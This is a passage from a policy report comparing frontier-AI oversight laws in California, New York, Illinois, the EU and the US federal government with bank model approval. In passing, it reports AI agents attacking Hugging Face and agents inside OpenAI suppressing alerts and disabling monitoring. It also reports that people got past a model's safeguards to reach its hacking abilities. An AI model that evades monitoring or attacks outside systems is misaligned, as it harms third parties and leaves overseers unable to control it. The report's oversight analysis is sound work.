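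The complaint's claims about access matter more for the comparison with banking. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The ECB could demand a bank's data without waiting for a loss, whereas California had to begin with a subpoena after the harm and was still complaining in court four months after the attack that it lacked the facts.

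### Evidence before rules

SB 53 grew out of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group appointed by Newsom published in June 2025, after he vetoed SB 1047. The report's approach has become known as "trust but verify", and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because developers hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

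Anthropic's experience supports the first half of this argument. If California had written the company's 2023 capability thresholds into law, officials would now be enforcing tests that the company finds inconclusive. A supervisor who had to approve frameworks in 2026 would have had few agreed standards to apply, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to banks' records of defaults. A published framework at least lets outsiders compare developers and find out which methods work.

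SB 53 is much weaker on verification. It requires no audit, gives no official a right to inspect a developer, and requires the developer only to describe how it uses outside assessors. The state can check that a framework exists and covers the required subjects, but it depends on an employee coming forward, a visible failure or a subpoena to learn whether the safeguards work or whether the company ran the tests it reported. New York and Illinois have since tried to fill some of this gap with a state oversight office and outside audits.

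SB 53 was designed to collect evidence, yet it did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, one of the year's most informative failures. Officials learned of the attack from OpenAI's voluntary announcement, and a company with more to hide might have said nothing. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which comes closer to the statute's provision on deception. If OpenAI reported this to Cal OES, the public cannot request the report, because incident reports are exempt from the records law.

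Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step and say that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They knew the people involved well. One of the writers has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. None of this makes their reasoning wrong, but developers hire from much the same pool of experts who could check their claims.

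The first official evidence is due in January 2027, when Cal OES must begin annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed and the Attorney General must begin annual reports on whistleblower disclosures. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information. The Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident.

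## New York and Illinois: a state oversight office and outside audits

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including the ten subjects a safety framework must cover and the duty of large developers to follow their own frameworks. New York added an office inside its financial regulator to receive developers' filings and write rules. Illinois added a yearly audit by an outside firm. Neither law gives an official or an auditor the power to reject a framework.

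| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
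| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

John Bailey compares the three laws in a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. New York's legislature at first wanted more than transparency.

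### The standard that New York removed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred releases of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That version also required developers to have reasonable safety protocols. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), contrasted this requirement with SB 53, under which a company could in effect announce that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The New York bill had originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

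Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the original text and replaced it with one close to SB 53.

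Her objection had some merit, because a developer cannot tell from the word "reasonable" which tests to run, and a court might have settled its meaning only after an accident. The Basel Committee faced the same problem with banks' models and wrote detailed minimum requirements for supervisors to apply. New York instead dropped the standard. The amended Act's opening findings still mention "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risk, but none of its binding sections requires it.

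The amended Act's requirements for a framework differ slightly from SB 53's. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, and New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical. New York's wording might still help the Attorney General challenge a framework too vague for anyone to tell whether the developer had followed it, but it would not help against one that describes weak safeguards in detail.

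### An AI office inside a bank supervisor

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, responsible for the law. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a compliance lawyer from an AI security company, in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

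To register, a large developer files a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more. The developer must also pay its share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

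That prohibition resembles a licensing rule, but the items the Act requires in the statement do not concern safety, and the Act does not provide for the office to reject a complete statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, so a large developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe any unpaid costs plus $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

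The office also receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. A developer that wants to send these summaries less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. But New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably still go unreported if nobody was hurt.

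The office sits inside a bank supervisor but does not have a bank supervisor's powers over AI developers. A bank supervisor that reads a worrying report can send examiners and order changes itself, whereas the Act does not authorise the office to inspect a developer or demand the test results behind a summary. Each developer must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act does not require the contact to answer them. The office can fine developers only for registration failures and unpaid costs. If it suspects a developer has broken its own framework, it can pass its information to the Attorney General, who has set up a separate unit to bring such cases.

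### What the office can require by rule

New York's office can write rules to implement the Act, which California's Attorney General cannot do under SB 53. It may also consider requiring more reporting or publication if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are information gathered after an incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office. So a developer does not yet have to send the office its framework, though the public can read it online. A submission rule would matter most if it covered the unredacted version, since the Act requires the developer only to keep the redacted information for five years. According to MultiState, the original bill would have let the Attorney General see the full text.

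Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's authority as broad, but it probably does not extend to approving developers' safeguards. The amended Act requires developers to describe their safeguards, and a rule letting the office reject inadequate ones would restore a duty that the legislature removed. The same limit would apply to the AI "kill switch" that Hochul has suggested the state might look into. The office could perhaps require developers to report whether they have one, but a requirement to build one would be much harder to defend in court.

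New York's office could still learn a good deal by using its reporting power to compare developers. The ECB learned most about banks' models by giving every inspection team the same data requests and comparing the answers. New York's office could similarly require all large developers to report their safety tests in a common format, including how many times they tried to get past a model's safeguards and how many attempts succeeded. It could then ask why one developer's results looked much better than the others', though it would have no power to check the figures on site.

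The office may also share what it receives with other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. He is concerned about models that developers use internally before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards than their public products. He notes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an OpenAI research model that had never been available to the public.

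California and Illinois will receive similar summaries directly, so the proposal would mainly benefit states that have no such law. Bank supervisors in different countries similarly need to share information because a bank's losses can cross borders. But the shared reports would contain only what developers had chosen to assess and summarise. The Act exempts shared reports from New York's public records law but cannot exempt them from another state's, so a developer that feared publication elsewhere might write a less informative summary.

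### The audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The act requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction requires an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices.

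The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to avoid a harsh report. The Act does not limit how many years a developer may keep the same firm or say whether the firm may also sell it advice. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff, so readers may learn of some of them.

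An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No public body has to license auditors or approve a developer's choice of auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, so the auditor sees far more than the state does. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. The Act guarantees access to "materials" without mentioning the model itself, so an auditor may have no right to rerun a safety test whose records it can check.

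In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

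The developer redacts the report, and the Attorney General and the state agency receive the redacted copy too. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act makes that access subject to redactions as well. Another clause protects any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters must have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The Attorney General might need a subpoena to get one.

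### Compliance and adequacy

The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risk and false statements. The section requires a developer to have a framework and follow it, but does not require the framework to be good enough. The word "adequacy" appears only in the list of subjects the framework must cover, which includes how the developer reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before release. An auditor would check that the developer carried out this review as described, but not whether it reached the right answer.

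The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them all. The Act describes a wider audit in the provision that lets a developer comply by following a suitable federal law instead. That law must require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. An audit of a risk assessment could reasonably cover whether the assessment was sound, but the narrower wording applies to the state's own audit.

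Suppose two developers give each new model the same 100 questions about handling dangerous pathogens, and both models answer 93 correctly. The first developer's framework requires stronger filters only above 95, so it releases its model without them. The second developer's threshold is 70, so it has to add the filters, but a fault leaves them off for the first three days after release. The first developer's auditor certifies that it complied, because it ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its own rule. The second developer's auditor reports a material deviation. Anyone who compared only the audit results would prefer the first developer, even though its model never had the stronger filters.

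An expert who read the two frameworks could notice the difference between 95 and 70, unless the developers had redacted the figures. The section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that called its filters strong when its own tests showed the opposite could fail the audit. It also allows only necessary redactions, and the auditor can see the redacted text. But a developer that openly described a weak threshold and kept to it would satisfy both rules.

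### Auditors, validators and examiners

The Illinois auditor has some features of a bank's validators and some of a supervisor's examiners.

| | Bank's own validation | Supervisory examination | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The bank | The supervisor | The developer |
| Who pays | The bank | Often the bank, through compulsory fees | The developer |
| Who sets the standard | Mainly regulators | Regulators | The state for the list of duties; the developer for the safeguards |
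| Who can stop use | The bank's managers | The supervisor | The developer's managers |

A bank's validators are usually its own employees, so an outside auditor should be more independent. The auditor's report is also partly public, which makes it harder to ignore. JPMorgan used 40 trading models that its own validators had rejected, and outsiders learned of this only after the losses. An AI developer that disregarded its auditor would have to publish the auditor's criticism within a month.

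The validator, however, has a better standard to check against, because banks must raise default estimates that keep proving too low, whatever their own policies say. A validator that worked like the Illinois auditor would confirm that the bank had used its chosen formula without checking how many borrowers had defaulted.

The Illinois audit differs even more from a supervisory examination. If bank examiners find a serious defect in a model, the supervisor can set a deadline for fixing it and limit the bank's use of the model in the meantime. The Illinois auditor can only recommend changes, and the developer may keep its model on the market while it considers them. The Attorney General can sue a developer for violating its framework and use the audit as evidence. But if the developer had followed a threshold that the auditor criticised as weak, there would be no violation to sue over.

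### The argument for auditing compliance first

Supporters of audits can reply that a promise is worth little until someone checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that, without outside verification, California could enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the problem, because the group could not look inside OpenAI as an auditor could have. An audit rule could also give careful developers credit for expensive safeguards that customers now have to take on trust, and it would make it harder for careless developers to make the same claims.

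The argument for the Illinois audit is good but limited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that in California and New York, developers describe outside review in their own frameworks. They can therefore promise very little of it. Illinois has made the audit compulsory. It has also tried to keep a weaker federal requirement from replacing it, though Congress could still override the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits at least as rigorous.

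Supporters also hope that the audits will create a profession. The Transparency Coalition, in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. Firms that audited several developers would learn which controls work, and others could learn from the public descriptions of their methods. Some of this learning may start before 2028, because Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit first. A trial would have some of the value of a bank's parallel run, since a developer could find missing records before they became a violation.

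The comparison with accountants is weaker on standards. An accountant checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. If every company could define profit for itself, an auditor could certify that it had applied its definition faithfully, but investors would learn very little. AI auditors are in much the same position, because developers set their own danger thresholds. Confidentiality may also slow the growth of common standards, because an auditor who cannot take notes away from one developer will find it hard to apply what they learned there to the next.

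Auditors helped develop accounting rules over decades, and AI auditors might help develop safety standards in the same way. A short amendment to the audit clause could later let Illinois extend the audit to cover whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Someone would still have to decide how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger protection, and an auditor whom the developer hires and pays is poorly placed to make that decision alone.

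## Government review without approval: the EU AI Office and the US pre-release programme

Public officials, rather than auditors paid by the developer, could judge a developer's danger thresholds. Officials in the EU and the US federal government now examine some of the most capable AI models, but neither place has a general rule that developers must wait for their approval before a release. EU officials work under a published law and can impose large fines. US officials work under an unpublished White House framework and an executive order that describes their programme as voluntary.

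### What developers send to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. It places its heaviest duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act covers more models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can therefore learn of a model while the company is still training it.

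The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by independent experts. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter sends the AI Office two main documents, a framework and a report on each model.

The framework sets out how the company will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The company must complete it at least two weeks before releasing its first model of this kind, and give the Office the unredacted text within five business days of completing it, so officials should have it about a week before the release.

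In the report on a model, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can see from these, for instance, that a model scored badly on a test of dangerous knowledge only because it refused to answer. The report is due by the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report on that day and the full one up to 15 business days later.

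A developer could therefore send its report and release the model on the same day, and officials would study the evidence while customers used the model.

The Code's substantive requirements go further than SB 53's. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable risk, allow a margin for uncertainty and not proceed with a model that fails them. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But the company writes the criteria and decides whether its own model meets them. The developer in the earlier example, which required stronger filters only above a test score of 95, could still release its model without them under the Code. It would, however, have to justify that figure to an official who had also read its competitor's framework.

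The Code also covers how a company organises its risk management. The European Commission report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The framework must describe who holds each one. Basel II similarly separates loan officers, risk control and internal audit. The report includes a detailed checklist because this part of the Code most needed clarifying.

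Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. This could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's definition. That is uncertain, because most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the EU's duties are clearest for models on the EU market.

### What signing the Code changes

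Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that does not sign must use other adequate means to convince the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the Code, and warned other companies to expect more requests for information.

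So officials can use the Code as a common text for comparing developers, and developers have a reason to accept it. But the Commission does not approve a signatory's framework, and it can still conclude later that the company has failed to reduce a risk as the Act requires.

### Powers to inspect, restrict and fine

The EU's duties took effect a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, including before release, and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to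 comply.

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a company, and it can fine the company for an incorrect or incomplete answer. If the information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

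The burden of proof is largely the reverse of that in banking, because the Commission must build a case against an AI model that customers may already be using. The Office could start an evaluation before the release, but the developer would not have to wait for the result. If a six-week evaluation began on the day of release, customers would have the model for at least that long. A recall would then work reasonably well if the model ran only on the developer's computers, but if the developer had published the weights, other people would keep their copies.

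The AI Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Commission also opened a channel for complaints from anyone, another for companies that build on a general-purpose model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. These matter because a developer's own report covers only what the developer noticed. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post.

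The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to raise the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

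These first steps gather information and do not limit what a company may sell. The AI Office is close to being a bank-style supervisor, but it cannot make a firm delay a release. Its influence before a release depends on whether developers believe it will act afterwards.

### The American order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on advanced AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

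The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those partners. The public may have to wait longer because the partners receive it first, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

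The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify as covered. The EU Code has a wider scope, but its signatories do not have to hand over the model itself before release.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House had considered going further. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected.

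The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those laws to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

### A framework for participants only

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. However, an official told Axios that unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

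Staff from more companies reviewed the document at meetings the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government planned to give details only to companies taking part. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covers and who may see it.

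Outsiders may also now learn less from the government's tests. The White House told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The US government has good reason to keep its cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile states would learn what American officials consider dangerous. But it could still say what evidence it expects, how long a review takes and who makes the decision without revealing the tests.

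### The events of June 2026

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

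The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the letter, remote access to a model also counted as an export, although three of the department's published opinions had treated remote use of software differently. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power already.

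On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company limited access at the government's request and had shared the partners' participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of partners at around 20 and reported that the government had approved their participation. Whether the government approved the partners or was only told about them is central to the argument about licensing.

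The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and promised the government access to future models and safeguards before release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light".

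### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The controls on Anthropic also showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. On this view, OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in form, since it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

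Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, reached the same conclusion from the right. He had called the order an involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed it, and wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him correct. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

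The administration bases its position on the text of the order, which calls the framework voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. Officials justified the controls on Anthropic separately, under export law, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the order could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory, because it cites no statute that would allow this, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. CSIS considered the order timid and thought it showed that opponents of regulation were still in control.

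Early readers of the order even disagreed about the cut in the government's time with a model, from 90 days in a draft to 30. CSIS saw it as a sign of lighter oversight. A commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the forum LessWrong, described the cut as a very small concession and the order as preparing the infrastructure for licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* took a middle position, accepting that the disclaimer ruled out an "FDA for AI" but pointing out that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is what a mandatory system would need.

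The licensing claim is convincing for the two companies and the few weeks it mainly concerns. Without permission, Anthropic could not offer its models to foreign users or, in practice, to anyone. OpenAI gave up a planned public launch and waited 13 days. Both then went ahead with the government's agreement, and the Commerce Secretary used the word "approve".

Conner's account is less convincing as a description of the whole programme. The controls applied to one company, rested on a different law and lasted 18 days. Conner infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, which is reasonable but not conclusive. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. Whether later developers could safely refuse a request depends partly on the framework, which outsiders cannot read.

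### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Even if the American programme works as licensing, it differs greatly from the approval a bank receives, mainly in what a firm can know beforehand and what it can do about an unfavourable decision.

| | ECB approval of a bank's model | EU AI Office | US programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the firm wait? | Yes, for a new model | No | Not under the order; OpenAI delayed its public launch on request |
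| Published criteria | Minimum requirements and a detailed guide | The Act and the Code, though developers set their own risk limits | None; the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Who makes the case? | The bank | The Commission, if it wants to restrict a model | Unclear |
| Reasons for decisions | Required | Required | Not required by the order |
| Appeal | Internal review board, then EU courts | EU courts | No right under the order; a lawsuit under other law is possible |

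A bank can compare its model with the minimum requirements years before applying for approval, and its supervisor can identify the requirement the model has failed. An American developer cannot check its model against a classified threshold, though it can ask officials whether a particular model is covered. Secret criteria also allow favouritism. Conner imagines an administration naming one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other, or withholding a model from a company it dislikes. He does not show that either has happened, but notes that the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over defence contracts when it imposed the controls. Published criteria would also make it easier for an honest official to refute an accusation of bias.

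The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models reach it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. The ECB also both interprets the rules and applies them to banks, but it consults on its interpretation and publishes it in a guide, which a bank can cite if it thinks an examiner has misapplied it.

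Officials' reasons for a decision matter to other firms as well as to the one concerned. Fox Business found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls on Anthropic. Anthropic's competitors could see that it had added filters, but not whether weaker filters would have been enough. The ECB does not usually publish its decisions on individual models either, but banks can learn what examiners look for from its guide and the published results of TRIM.

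A bank can respond before the ECB refuses its application, and afterwards it can ask a review board to reconsider and then go to court. A developer facing a restriction under the AI Act also gets reasons and, normally, a hearing, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce a fine. The American order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter, arguing partly that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Such a case is harder to win because the department's export decisions are exempt from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. A developer that agrees to an informal request is in an even weaker position because there is no formal decision to challenge.

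### What Congress might add

Conner does not object to government power to stop a dangerous release, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This power would resemble the AI Office's powers more than a bank supervisor's, because developers would still not need permission for ordinary releases.

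The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that in September six companies signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

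The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make such audits compulsory. An audit requirement would not by itself give any official the power to approve a framework or a release, so the bill would probably bring US federal law closer to Illinois's approach than to Basel II's.

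## Which approval safeguards could transfer to AI

An AI law could adopt some of the safeguards in bank model approval without adopting all of them. Each safeguard works for banks because of a particular condition, such as a long record of defaults or a fallback for a bank whose model fails. AI developers already meet some of these conditions, and a public authority could create a few of the others.

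### Minimum standards and proof before use

The Basel Committee could write detailed minimum requirements because supervisors already knew how loan estimates usually go wrong. It could also define a term such as "default" once for every bank. Frontier AI has few common definitions, and both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice let each developer set its own limits. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier models much as the US approves aircraft designs, lists writing specific and complete requirements among its main difficulties.

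A supervisor could begin with security, which is less disputed. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new AI rules but supports concrete security requirements for training. OpenAI's measures include cutting off live internet access, putting several layers of isolation around its training systems and using its strongest models to test those defences. An examiner can check all of these without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

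Standards for capability tests would be harder to write but feasible. To make developers' scores comparable, they would fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and require testers to remove the model's safety filters. How dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger protection is a political choice that no test can settle. The Basel Committee made a similar choice when it decided that capital should cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

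Requiring proof before use works only if there is evidence before the approval decision. A bank applying to use an internal model has at least five years of default data and three years' experience with its rating system. A new AI model has no such record, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer can still gather some evidence by testing the model in isolation and then releasing it to a small group of customers. It could also run a new safety framework alongside the old one, applying both sets of thresholds to its next model and reporting where the results differ.

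A bank supervisor can refuse to approve an internal model because the bank can use the standardised approach instead. An AI supervisor would need an equivalent for developers whose own frameworks it rejected, such as a standard framework with cautious thresholds and fixed safeguards.

The law would also have to define "use" to cover work inside the company as well as public releases. Some proposals would require a developer to evaluate an internal model before using it to build a successor. Lorica finds this practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough.

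### The use test and independent validation

The use test works because a bank that underestimates a borrower's risk also charges that borrower too little. AI developers do not set prices according to the risk of a catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people, so a developer that underestimated that risk would face no such penalty.

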